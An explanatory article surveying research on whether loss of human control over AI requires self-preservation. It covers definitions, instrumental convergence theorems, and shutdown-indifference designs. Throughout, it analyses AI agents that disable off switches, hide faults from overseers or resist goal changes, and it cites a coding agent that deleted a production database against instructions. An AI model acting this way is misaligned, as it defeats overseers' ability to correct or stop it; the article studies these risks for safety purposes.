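# Whether loss of control requires AI self-preservation

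## What "loss of control" and "self-preservation" mean

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop AI systems, or the affairs those systems run. Correction means noticing what a system is doing wrong, stopping it and undoing the effects. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) traces the worry about losing control to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. Today, the usual account of how control would fail is based on self-preservation. An AI system acts to avoid shutdown, people try to shut it down and fail, and after that nobody can correct it.

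That account suggests that developers could prevent loss of control by building AI systems with no stake in their own survival. If systems can escape human control only by protecting themselves, this would remove the danger, and developers could give such systems as much work and authority as they like. But if control can also fail in other ways, developers would have fixed only one problem and might have grown careless about the rest. Whether loss of control requires self-preservation depends on what the two terms mean, and writers on AI safety use both for several different things.

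### What counts as losing control

Most of the policy discussion relies on two official definitions. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, a guidance document under the EU's AI Act, counts as loss of control any risk that arises because people can no longer reliably steer, change or switch off a model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, defines the term more narrowly. One or more general-purpose AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) changed the last condition to require that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

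The 2025 edition also divides loss of control into two kinds. In active loss of control, an AI system acts against or around human oversight, whether or not anyone designed it to. In passive loss of control, people rely on AI so heavily that their oversight stops having any effect. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises how this happens. Competitive pressure and trust lead people to delegate important decisions to AI systems, the decisions become too complex or opaque to follow, and eventually nobody can usefully intervene, even if no system resists.

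Bengio and colleagues limit their 2026 discussion of loss of control to active loss of control, and partly cover over-reliance in a separate section on human autonomy. Uuk and colleagues narrow the subject further, to active loss caused by systems that seek power. Both choices are defensible ways to keep a study manageable, but someone who read only these two works could easily conclude that loss of control always involves an AI that resists human control.

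Gruetzemacher, who writes about how to respond once control has gone, draws nearly the same line under other names. His adversarial loss of control involves a system that intentionally undermines human control. His accidental loss of control comes from structural causes: societies that have depended on AI for so long that they have lost the skills to do without it, or groups of AI agents that interact faster than people can supervise. His reason for the division is practical. An adversary adapts to whatever the responders do, whereas an accidental process stops once somebody breaks the connections that sustain it. (That is reassuring only if somebody is willing to break them.)

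*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives a much broader account. It argues that people who write about losing control rarely explain what control is, and defines being in control as being able to set goals and reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world, or a range of states, that someone wants. Goals must be plausibly attainable, so nobody loses control by failing to travel faster than light. They also can't be inevitable, so humanity does not control the sunrise.

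Control in this sense requires four things. People must be able to set goals and later revise them. They need a working control loop, in which they sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. They need enough capacity to deal with disturbances, which cyberneticists call requisite variety. And the goals of the various parts of an organisation or society must agree well enough with one another and with the goals of the whole. AI can damage any of the four. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. The disturbances multiply while the courts' capacity stays the same, so judges lose some control over the cases before them. The example illustrates a central point for Chin and colleagues, that people can lose control without any AI gaining it.

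Under such a broad definition, loss of control is very common. Chin and colleagues accept this, and say that such losses have existed for a long time. They therefore insist on always specifying who has lost control and at what level. For example, a firm can lose control of its customer service but keep control of its strategy.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, start from the outcomes instead. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control in them, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to put a price on. They then ranked these by severity (how many people the event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Three degrees came out of the exercise:

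- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain. Stix and colleagues do not regard these as loss of control proper.
- Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
- Strict loss of control covers harm that is maximally severe and permanent. The remaining four scenarios belong here, and all four end in human extinction.

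The threshold between Deviation and the other categories is about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure adapted from a United States government assessment of national risks. The least expensive of the 12 scenarios costs around $30 billion.

For Stix and colleagues, persistence covers both how hard it is to prevent the AI system from doing further harm and how hard it is to interrupt the harmful process it has already started. That process can continue without the system. Two of the 12 scenarios are engineered pandemics, and a pathogen would keep spreading even if the AI system that helped design it were shut down.

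Stix and colleagues had no separate way to measure persistence, so their ranking uses the same estimate of economic damage for both axes. Their chart therefore cannot distinguish a severe but brief event from a mild but permanent one. Gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation, would be the obvious example of a mild but permanent event, but they leave it out of scope because of its uncertain nature.

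The definitions disagree about a 2025 incident in which an AI coding agent wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions not to change anything. Read literally, the Code of Practice counts this as loss of control, because the users could not reliably direct the system. The *International AI Safety Report* does not, because regaining control was simple. Stix and colleagues classify it as Deviation. They argue that the Code's drafters cannot have meant to include it, since the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, one with a significant impact on the EU market. On Chin and colleagues' account, the company did lose control, at the modest level of keeping its own data. The incident was a lapse in direction that harmed the people concerned, but it was not loss of control in the sense given at the start, because they could still direct, correct or stop the system afterwards.

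The choice of definition can settle whether loss of control requires self-preservation. Chin and colleagues count a flood of fake court filings as loss of control, so on their account self-preservation is plainly unnecessary. If the term covers only the active, power-seeking kind, self-preservation is almost part of the definition. Settling the question in either of these ways has little value. A definition that covers both active and passive loss of control, but requires that people have really lost the ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system, leaves the question open.

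None of the official definitions requires self-preservation. The full wording of the Code, reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), lists possible sources of the risk, including deception, self-replication, power-seeking behaviour and resistance to goal modification. It does not mention self-preservation by name. Barrett and colleagues use a method from safety engineering, where control is lost whenever a system leaves its safe limits. They point out that this can happen while every AI component operates exactly as its developers trained it to.

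### Three things called self-preservation

Suppose an AI system is still running a year after the people around it should have switched it off. It may have protected itself because it values continued operation for its own sake (self-preservation as an end), or only because it had to keep running to achieve some other goal (instrumental self-preservation). Or it may have done nothing to protect itself, and be running because people kept it running (mere persistence).

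Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, gives the difference between the two motives a mathematical form. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. An agent with survival as its end follows whichever policy makes this sum largest on average:

$$x_0 + \gamma x_1 + \gamma^2 x_2 + \gamma^3 x_3 + \cdots$$

Here $x_t$ equals 1 if the agent is running at time $t$ and 0 if it is not, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later times count for less. Such an agent maximises its expected time in operation and nothing else. An agent for which survival is only a means follows the policy that does the same for a different sum:

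$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward the agent receives at time $t$. The second formula has no term for survival, which matters to the agent only because an agent that has stopped running collects no further reward.

A reward-maximiser will accept shutdown if the reward for it is large enough, but a survival-maximiser will refuse however large the reward is. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step while it runs, and is offered a one-time reward $R$ for shutting down immediately. For a reward-maximiser with discount factor $\gamma$, running forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 if $\gamma$ is 0.99. It will resist shutdown if $R$ is 50 and choose it if $R$ is 150. If $R$ is exactly 100, it has no preference between stopping and continuing, a condition called shutdown indifference.

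If no payment is offered, though, both agents resist. Altman argues that this is the normal situation, because in most environments the two kinds of agent can behave identically, and watching them will not reliably reveal which is which. To tell them apart by behaviour, an observer needs a case where the goal and survival call for different actions.

The difference matters for proposals to build systems without self-preservation, because a system that places no intrinsic value on its own existence might still resist shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom as saying that such agents would, under a fairly wide range of conditions, still care about survival as a means to their final goals. This is part of the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many of the same intermediate steps are useful for very different goals. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*,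 Cheng Siong Chin (2026) applies the thesis to the shutdown resistance already seen in experiments with current AI agents, and attributes that resistance to the pursuit of goals by systems with tools and an awareness of their situation, not to a survival instinct. Removing self-preservation therefore means removing the instrumental kind as well, which is much harder than leaving out an instinct.

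A system can persist without any motive to survive. Banks still run decades-old programs because replacing them is expensive and frightening. One of Gruetzemacher's accidental cases is a society that has become overdependent on its AI systems and cannot collectively decide to shut them off. Market selection can work in the same direction. Firms maintain and copy the systems that customers keep paying for and retire the others, so after enough rounds the remaining systems are the ones people find hardest to give up. These systems can look skilled at survival even though none of them has a preference for it, so trying to remove such a preference would change nothing.

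The literature uses "persistence" in at least two other ways. Stix and colleagues use it to mean how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Bengio and colleagues use it to mean a system's ability to keep operating despite attempts to shut it down, for instance by copying its own code and weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) to new hardware. They hold that active loss of control would require this ability. That does not imply that loss of control requires self-preservation, because a system may have either the ability or the inclination to survive a shutdown attempt without having the other.

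### Four claims and a test

People who say that self-preservation is what makes AI dangerous may be making any of four claims.

One claim is that loss of control requires self-preservation. This is the claim that would make removing self-preservation work as a remedy. It is also the easiest to refute, because a single workable route to loss of control without self-preservation would disprove it. But if that route is very improbable, the refutation is of little use to a developer, who could treat self-preservation as the whole problem and hardly ever be wrong.

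Another claim is that self-preservation is sufficient for loss of control, so any system that has it will bring about loss of control. Hardly anyone defends this explicitly, and it is surely false as a general claim. Bengio and colleagues list three factors that loss of control would need: capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. Self-preservation could supply at most the propensity. A weak program on a machine with no network connection threatens nobody, even if it strongly prefers to stay switched on.

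The weaker claim, that self-preservation raises the probability of loss of control, allows for other routes to it. The last claim is that if control fails, the result is worse, or harder to reverse, when the system involved protects itself. Uuk and colleagues hold that a system that resists correction is qualitatively harder to recover from than one that merely behaves unpredictably. Gruetzemacher's reasons are that a contained system might have left dormant copies of itself on other devices, might deceive or persuade the people trying to eradicate it, or might restart itself once they relax. These arguments rest on how an adversary could behave, and there is no record of real recoveries to check them against. They would still hold if self-preservation did not make the initial loss of control more likely.

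The claim that self-preservation is necessary for loss of control is easily confused with the claim that it contributes to it. Uuk and colleagues make both, describing self-preservation in one place as one of eight properties that threat models identify as necessary for loss of control, and in another as one that contributes to it. They also grant that control could be lost to a system that is merely unpredictable and doesn't seek power, but they set that case aside. They say they do not model how the eight properties work together, which one would need to know to decide between the two claims.

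The claims can be distinguished by removing self-preservation from a route by which people might lose control of AI, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether they still lose control. This removes the motive in both its forms, so that the system is indifferent to its own shutdown. The system keeps its other goals, its capabilities (including any ability to copy itself), and the permissions people have given it. The pressures on the firms and states that use it also stay the same, as does mere persistence, since it is a fact about people and markets.

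Removing only self-preservation as an end would make the test too easy to pass, because an agent with an ordinary goal would still resist shutdown as a means to that goal. Removing the goal as well would bias the test in the other direction. An agent without goals does nothing, so its harmlessness would not be evidence about the role of self-preservation.

The same comparison gives a measure of how much self-preservation matters. Write $P(L)$ for the probability of loss of control as things stand, and $P(L_{-S})$ for what that probability would be with self-preservation removed and all else held fixed. Then

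$$\text{marginal contribution} = P(L) - P(L_{-S})$$

If self-preservation is necessary for loss of control, $P(L_{-S})$ is zero and the marginal contribution is all of $P(L)$. If self-preservation makes no difference, the marginal contribution is zero. The marginal contribution could even be negative, because a system's clumsy early attempt to avoid shutdown might frighten people into taking precautions, and they would not get that warning without self-preservation.

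Simply comparing systems that protect themselves with systems that do not would not show how much danger self-preservation adds. Self-protecting systems are also likely to be more capable and more persistent in pursuing their goals, and those traits are dangerous in their own right. Attributing the whole difference to self-preservation would therefore be a mistake.

The marginal contribution of self-preservation also differs from the probability that a self-protecting system takes control. Suppose there are only two routes to loss of control, independent of each other: one that requires self-preservation, with probability $a$, and one that doesn't, with probability $b$. The chance that at least one happens is $a + b - ab$. Removing self-preservation leaves only the second route, so the marginal contribution is $a(1-b)$, which is less than $a$. Removing self-preservation therefore reduces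 the risk by less when people are more likely to lose control in some other way, even if the self-protecting route is just as likely as before.

Holding everything else fixed is also artificial in one respect, because people who knew that a system would never resist shutdown would probably trust it with more, watch it less closely and give it access they would otherwise have withheld. The test keeps their behaviour constant, which is right for isolating the effect of the motive. But a developer deciding whether to rely on shutdown-indifferent systems would have to account for the extra delegation, which raises the risk.

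The marginal contribution covers only the claim about probability and, in the limiting case, the claim about necessity. Assessing severity requires separately comparing how bad and how lasting the loss is when a system defends its position and when none does. In one scenario that Stix and colleagues examined, an AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. Without this resistance, the administrators may still be locked out on the first day, but they would not stay locked out as long.

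## The argument that self-preservation is what makes control fail

The case for treating self-preservation as central to loss of control rests on an argument about goals. An AI system with a goal can do nothing more to achieve it once people switch the system off, so it has a reason to stop them. The argument does not depend on what the goal is, so it should apply to almost any goal, including harmless ones.

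### From a goal to a reason to survive

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources with no regard for anyone else's safety. Nobody would have to program these behaviours, because they follow from acting rationally towards a goal. Omohundro took this reasoning from microeconomics, as Cheng Siong Chin explains. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) later shortened the argument to one sentence about chess.

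Stuart Russell, also a computer scientist, made the argument famous with the example of a robot that fetches coffee. He said that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The robot only has to work out that no coffee will arrive if somebody turns it off on the way; it doesn't have to fear being turned off. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney traces the line about coffee to a 2019 book by Russell.

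Bostrom (2012) stated the conditions more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will*. An agent has a reason to continue existing if its goal extends some way into the future and it can do things later that make success more likely. Bostrom also disliked Omohundro's word for such tendencies, "drives", because it suggests an urge that the system feels and struggles with. Most people have good reasons to file a tax return, for example, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it.

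Some means, such as survival, are useful for so many goals that Bostrom infers many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. This is the instrumental convergence thesis, and most of the later dispute is about that inference.

A small example shows how the reasoning works. An agent earns 1 point for every step it runs, for at most 10 steps. There is a probability of one half that people will switch it off after step 5. Before it starts, it can disable the switch at a cost of 1 point. Its expected scores are:

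$$\text{allow shutdown} = \tfrac{1}{2}\times 10 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 5 = 7.5 \qquad\qquad \text{disable the switch} = 10 - 1 = 9$$

An agent that maximises its expected score disables the switch. The points could stand for games of chess or cups of coffee, and neither sum includes any value for survival.

The result depends on how likely shutdown is and how many points the agent loses by disabling the switch. If the probability of shutdown is $p$ and disabling the switch loses the agent $c$ points, it can expect $10 - 5p$ points from allowing shutdown and $10 - c$ from disabling the switch, so it disables the switch only if $c$ is less than $5p$. If disabling the switch loses it 1 point, the agent leaves the switch alone whenever it puts the probability of shutdown below 20%.

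The agent's choice also depends on what happens after the shutdown. If people would replace it with a slightly worse system that earns 0.8 points a step towards the same goal, allowing shutdown is worth $\tfrac{1}{2}\times 10 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times(5+4) = 9.5$. This is more than the 9 it expects from resisting, so the agent allows the shutdown. If people would instead leave the agent running but change its goal after step 5, so that its later work is worthless by its original standard, the expected total is the same as for shutdown without a replacement, and the agent resists.

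Bostrom calls preserving goals in a sense more fundamental than survival. Software can copy itself, so losing one running copy may not matter much to the agent's plans, but a change to its goals does. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes a chess robot that resists attempts to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

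The 10-step example assumes a goal that rewards every extra step of operation. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues published a mathematical result meant to cover goals in general. The philosopher David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out a simplified version of it before criticising it.

The model is a Markov decision problem, a standard way to describe choices that unfold over time. There is a finite set of states, and each action takes the agent from one state to another. Each state carries a reward, with a discount factor $\gamma$ as in Altman's formulas. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns a larger discounted total. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state $s$ as roughly how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the rewards that the states might carry:

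$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the expected discounted reward from following the best policy from state $s$ under reward function $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ excludes the reward for starting in $s$, and the fraction in front keeps the quantity bounded as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues then compare states by the futures they open up. If the futures available from one state include a relabelled copy of all the futures available from another, the state with more futures has at least as much power under most reward functions. Actions that lead to the larger set of futures also tend to be optimal, provided that the agent can't reach those futures in some other way. "Most" here means that shuffling any assignment of rewards to states in every possible way produces at least as many versions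 that favour the larger set of futures as favour the smaller one.

In a three-state example, an agent must settle permanently in room A, room B or a shutdown state, each with a different reward. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of the six ways to assign the rewards, so the optimal policy avoids it in the other four. With 99 rooms instead of two, the optimal policy avoids shutdown in 99 cases out of 100. Shutdown is usually not optimal because it is one state among many and leads to no others. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they physically could. They also conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

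The theorem does not directly describe the models that AI companies train. It concerns optimal policies, which training does not produce. Developers adjust a language model until its outputs score well, but the model need not calculate or maximise any reward when it runs. The theorem also counts reward functions without accounting for how likely each is. Developers train towards particular behaviour, and a shuffled version of the resulting values may be one that no training process would produce.

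Thorstad calls this problem motivational inertness. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut itself down, no matter how many shuffled versions of those values would lead it to do something else. The number of such versions would matter only if slightly different training could easily have given the agent the shuffled values, which the theorem doesn't establish.

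Thorstad's other example replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the case with two rooms, replacing the shutdown state with ten dream states would make Dreamland the optimal choice in ten cases out of twelve. Either people can make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would value all the dream states about equally and treat them as one. If the agent would treat them as one, we can learn little about shutdown by counting states either. The theorem is mathematically sound for a particular way of counting, but it is weak evidence about what any real system would do.

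### How far the convergence goes

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow makes a more general objection, that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many of his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because of the time it would take and the chance that he would fail.

He then grants that an AI's desires might be a random draw from all possible desires, and asks what a rational agent with those desires would do. He assumes that the draw favours no outcome over any other. In a one-off decision, the agent is then exactly as likely to prefer any option A to another option B as the reverse, so it is as likely to allow a shutdown as to resist it. The agent in the 10-step example resisted because its goal rewarded it for running, but a random draw is just as likely to produce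 an agent that prefers that the switch work.

Gallow does find that agents with random desires lean towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping their desires, and towards choices that leave them more choices later. Suppose an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes and the agent's preferences among them are random, today's prize is its favourite only one time in ten, so it usually waits. Shutdown resembles taking today's prize because it also leaves the agent no later choices.

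Even so, Gallow denies that this amounts to a tendency towards self-preservation. He imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game with the agent alive, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death and the same choice again if it survives. Because roulette leads to more choices, the agent will probably play. But the example works only because the safe option ends the game. An agent that is safely alive would normally have many further choices, so staying alive and keeping options open would usually go together.

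Tarsney defends a limited version of the convergence thesis. He treats an agent's situation as the set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) that it could bring about from there. A destroyed agent has only one lottery, the one that results from its absence. A surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has others besides, so survival offers the larger set. Tarsney proves that an agent with random preferences is strictly more likely to choose the larger set. If that set extends the smaller one in every direction, almost any agent would even make some sacrifice or take some risk to get it.

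Gallow and Tarsney disagree partly because they describe outcomes differently. For Tarsney, doing nothing while alive and not existing can lead to the same outcome. Gallow treats them as different worlds, and an agent might care which of them it is in. Tarsney's description suits a coffee robot well, but it suits an agent less well if training gave that agent views about how it should treat its operators, because it then cares whether the switch worked.

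Tarsney also acknowledges limits to his result. Most real choices open some options and close others, and no general ranking by power can then predict what an unknown agent will do. Two agents that both prefer more power to less may choose differently, because one that finds nearly every outcome acceptable mainly wants protection against the few bad ones, while one that is hard to please wants better odds of the few good ones. Tarsney thinks the convergence thesis predicts much more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. The thesis may predict little in a world of many strong competitors, where trying to seize power is risky.

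Gallow concedes that an agent may well refuse a shutdown that people intend to use to change its desires, because agents tend to preserve their desires. This matters for control because correcting a system's goals is one of the main reasons to shut it down.

Thorstad adds that an agent with a reason to survive may not act on it, because agents have several aims at once. He would find the money from a bank robbery useful, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. In the 10-step example, suppose that the agent also counts defying its operators as a loss of 3 points. Disabling the switch is then worth 6, less than the 7.5 for allowing shutdown, so the agent leaves the switch alone. The argument from Omohundro to Tarsney makes a good case that agents with goals reaching into the future will have some reason to avoid shutdown. It doesn't establish that this reason will outweigh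 their other aims, because that depends on what those aims are and how much weight training has given them.

### From a correctable error to a defended one

Danger arises from a goal conflict, a difference between what a system is pursuing and what the people in charge now want. A system that would resist shutdown but does exactly what people want is not dangerous, because nobody needs to switch it off.

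Thorstad similarly objects that Turner and colleagues' result about resistance to shutdown does not show that an AI system would have a harmful aim to begin with. Shutdown avoidance fits most naturally into the wider argument as a reply to people who say that a misbehaving system would be easy to switch off.

In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the astronauts decide to disconnect the ship's computer, HAL 9000, after it makes an error that casts doubt on its reliability. HAL finds out and kills most of the crew. The astronauts could have dealt with the original error by disconnecting HAL, but it became a catastrophe because HAL acted to stop them.

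Resistance to correction could make a lasting failure much more likely even if the system makes no more errors. The probability of a lasting failure is the probability of a serious error multiplied by the probability that people then fail to correct it. In an invented example, a system has a 10% chance of making a serious error, and people fail to correct one error in twenty when the system doesn't resist. The chance of a lasting failure is then 0.5%. If resistance raises the share of errors left uncorrected to one in two, the chance rises to 5%, ten times as high.

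Self-preservation can interfere with every part of correction. A self-preserving system that expects people to shut it down once they notice a fault has a reason to hide the fault and to resist when they try to stop it. If it stays running, it can keep working against their attempts to undo the damage. This is the best reason to treat self-preservation as central to loss of control. People routinely deploy software with faults and fix them later, which is safe only if the software doesn't resist being fixed.

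Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, has repeatedly warned about AI agents that come to pursue their own survival. He favours building capable systems that are not agents. This goes further than removing a wish to survive, because a system that pursues no goals also has no reason to seek survival as a means to them. The 2026 edition of the report is more cautious and lists a harmful propensity as only one of three conditions for loss of control.

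The preprint *Existential Indifference* (Mao, 2026) makes the strongest version of this argument. It calls self-preservation the "structural root of misalignment", the motive behind deception, protection of goals and resistance to shutdown. Mao proposes a system that does not care whether it continues to exist. The design draws on clinical and philosophical accounts of the suicidal state of mind, but adopts only the lack of concern for one's own future, not the suffering. Mao does not endorse suicide. Mao considers this indifference necessary but not sufficient for a safely aligned superintelligence.

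The formal definition compares two states of the world, $s$ and $s'$, that differ only in whether the agent is running. The agent has existential indifference if, for every such pair,

$$U(s) - U(s') = G(s) - G(s')$$

where $U$ is how much the agent values a state and $G$ is how far that state achieves its goal. The agent values its own operation exactly as much as its operation contributes to the goal, with nothing added for being alive.

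But the agent in the 10-step example already meets this condition. It values running only for the points, and it still disables the switch because doing so yields 9 points rather than 7.5. The definition rules out self-preservation as an end but not as a means. Mao partly acknowledges this. In one of the preprint's examples, an indifferent system that maintains an archive of human knowledge may still resist an unjustified shutdown because its goal would suffer. Mao also concedes that indifference removes only the self-interested motive for deception. A system might still deceive people to serve its goal.

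To close the gap, Mao adds rewards for stepping aside when a better successor exists, and a rule that forbids the system from treating its own existence as a variable in its planning. These additions provide most of the protection against instrumental self-preservation, and they go well beyond indifference as Mao defines it. A capable system might still get around the rule by redescribing its survival as "task continuity", a problem Mao leaves open.

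The evidence in Mao's preprint does not settle the matter either. Mao scored 600 texts from six model variants for wording that suggested indifference, and found that fine-tuning on 500 synthetic examples shifted the wording in the intended direction. This shows that training can change how a model writes about its own end, but Mao did not test whether the fine-tuned model would also be less likely to resist shutdown.

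### The argument that machines have no survival drive

The sceptics begin with the origin of survival instincts. In an essay for Human Progress, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that animals cling to life because natural selection removed the ones that didn't. He argues that AI systems have no such history, and that their development is closer to the breeding of domestic animals, in which people select for friendliness and obedience. Boudry makes an exception for AI systems that replicate in the wild or fight for survival without human supervision, and thinks self-replicating AI should probably be banned.

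Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has long argued that a wish to dominate comes from evolution and does not follow from intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Boudry quotes, agrees and jokes that women are a highly intelligent form of life that never became ruthless conquerors. But the joke is about domination, and a creature can protect its own life without wanting to rule anyone. Boudry concedes in a footnote that women have a survival instinct too.

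This objection is right that a machine need not fear death just because people do, and Bostrom made the same point in 2012. But Omohundro and Bostrom never relied on a survival instinct. They argued that an agent would resist shutdown because shutdown would keep it from achieving its goals, and that reason applies even if the agent did not evolve.

Boudry also answers the instrumental argument, which he thinks relies on an ambiguity in the word "goal". A chess program has a goal in a loose sense, but that goal is confined to one game or even one move. No chess program resists when someone switches it off just before checkmate, and Boudry says language models don't resist interruption either. He therefore argues that developers should give AI systems conditional goals, which apply only while the systems are running and are always subject to further instructions. Developers might also specify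 that any resistance to shutdown reduces the reward to zero.

The instrumental argument assumes that a system can reason about being shut down. An ordinary chess program represents the board but not the plug, so it cannot plan to protect the plug. Omohundro's robot acts in the physical world and can reason about the people around it. Future AI systems could resemble either, but developers have strong reasons to build systems more like the robot. Chin points out that an agent that gives up at every setback is useless for long projects, so developers want agents that persist. But an agent that is too persistent treats a human's order to stop as another obstacle. A language model that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps is already closer to this kind of agent than a chatbot that waits for the next question.

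Boudry's conditional goals are also harder to specify than they look. The agent in the 10-step example earns points only while it is running, so it has an incentive to keep running. A penalty for resistance works if it always applies. But if it applies only when people notice, and they notice with probability $q$, disabling the switch is worth $9(1-q)$, which is still more than 7.5 whenever $q$ is below one in six. A goal that is truly subject to further instructions would solve the problem, but building one is itself a research problem.

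Sceptics therefore can't infer that future systems won't preserve themselves from the lack of a survival drive alone. They must also show that those systems will lack goals for which survival is useful. Even then, it wouldn't follow that the systems pose no danger, because self-preservation isn't necessary for harm. Russell imagined a system that is asked to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every living person tumours to run its trials. The harm comes from how the system pursues the cure, which it could do without considering its own survival.

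Boudry's own essay contains a milder example. He calls current AI agents unpredictable and often incoherent, and warns against giving them unrestricted access to email and bank accounts, but insists that the risk doesn't come from any stable disposition in the agents. An agent with no survival drive can evidently still be too dangerous to trust with a bank account, although losing money is far less serious than losing control of AI.

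Boudry and Mao nearly agree on what developers should build. Mao believes self-preservation is the root of the problem and wants systems that are indifferent to their own continuation. Boudry believes the fear of self-preserving machines is mostly a projection of human instincts, but he also says an AI should always be indifferent when authorised people shut it down. Such indifference would keep the off switch working, but people would still have to discover that something was wrong and reach the switch before the system did something they could not undo.

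## How an agent indifferent to its own shutdown can still remove human control

Researchers have proposed two main ways to build an agent that doesn't care whether people switch it off. One compensates the agent for whatever it loses by stopping, and the other trains it to have no preference about how long it runs. Both leave the agent's goal in place, so neither changes what the agent is prepared to do while it is running.

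An agent can be indifferent to its own shutdown and still fail nearly all the demands that Nate Soares and colleagues made when they posed the shutdown problem in 2015. As Thorstad recounts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), they asked for agents that tolerate or assist attempts to alter them or turn them off, don't manipulate or deceive their programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve people's ability to correct them as the agents change. Soares and colleagues called such agents corrigible.

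### Compensating the agent

Stuart Armstrong's proposal of 2015, usually called utility indifference, adds a correcting term to the agent's utility function, the quantity it tries to maximise. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, describe the term as one that varies so that the agent always expects the same utility from shutting down as from continuing. Soares and colleagues examined a similar scheme. If $V_{\text{on}}$ is what the agent expects to earn from now on if it keeps running, and $V_{\text{off}}$ is what it expects if people switch it off, the compensation on shutdown is

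$$C = V_{\text{on}} - V_{\text{off}}$$

Without compensation, the agent in the 10-step example disables the switch, for 9 points against 7.5. Shutdown after step 5 costs it the last 5 points, so the compensation is 5, and the sums become:

$$\text{allow shutdown} = \tfrac{1}{2}\times 10 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times(5+5) = 10 \qquad\qquad \text{disable the switch} = 10 - 1 = 9$$

The agent now leaves the switch alone, no matter how likely shutdown is, because it gets 10 points either way and would waste any resources it used on the switch.

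The compensation has to be the right size, though. If it were 7 points, a certain shutdown would be worth 12 and leaving shutdown to chance would be worth 11, so the agent would give up as much as 1 point to get itself switched off, perhaps by misbehaving until somebody shut it down. A fixed amount can also become too small. Suppose the agent discovers a way to earn 3 points a step after step 5. With compensation still at 5, allowing shutdown is worth 15 and disabling the switch is worth 19, so the agent resists shutdown again. This is why Armstrong's term has to vary with the agent's own prospects.

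Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls indifference to shutdown a knife edge. He cites two theorems, one of them from Soares and colleagues, according to which ordinary rational agents will rarely lack a preference about when they stop. If an agent values a short run and a long run exactly equally, any small improvement to the long run makes it prefer the long run, and any small improvement to the short run makes it seek shutdown.

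Utility indifference keeps the agent indifferent between shutting down and continuing to run by continually recalculating a compensating term in its utility function. This requires a utility function that designers can edit, and language models aren't built with one. Cullen and colleagues identify three proposals for shutdownable agents that have some experimental support, and utility indifference isn't among them.

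### An agent with no preference about how long it runs

Thornley proposes an alternative that doesn't depend on an exact balance. He calls a possible "life" of the agent a trajectory, and wants agents that have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Such an agent may prefer a 10-step trajectory with many paperclips to a 10-step trajectory with few. But it has no preference between any 5-step trajectory and any 10-step trajectory, however good or bad either one is.

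He defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it reliably chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. For example, someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chips over plain mint. This pattern is possible, but ordinary utility numbers can't represent it, because pistachio would need the same utility as both mints even though one mint is preferred to the other.

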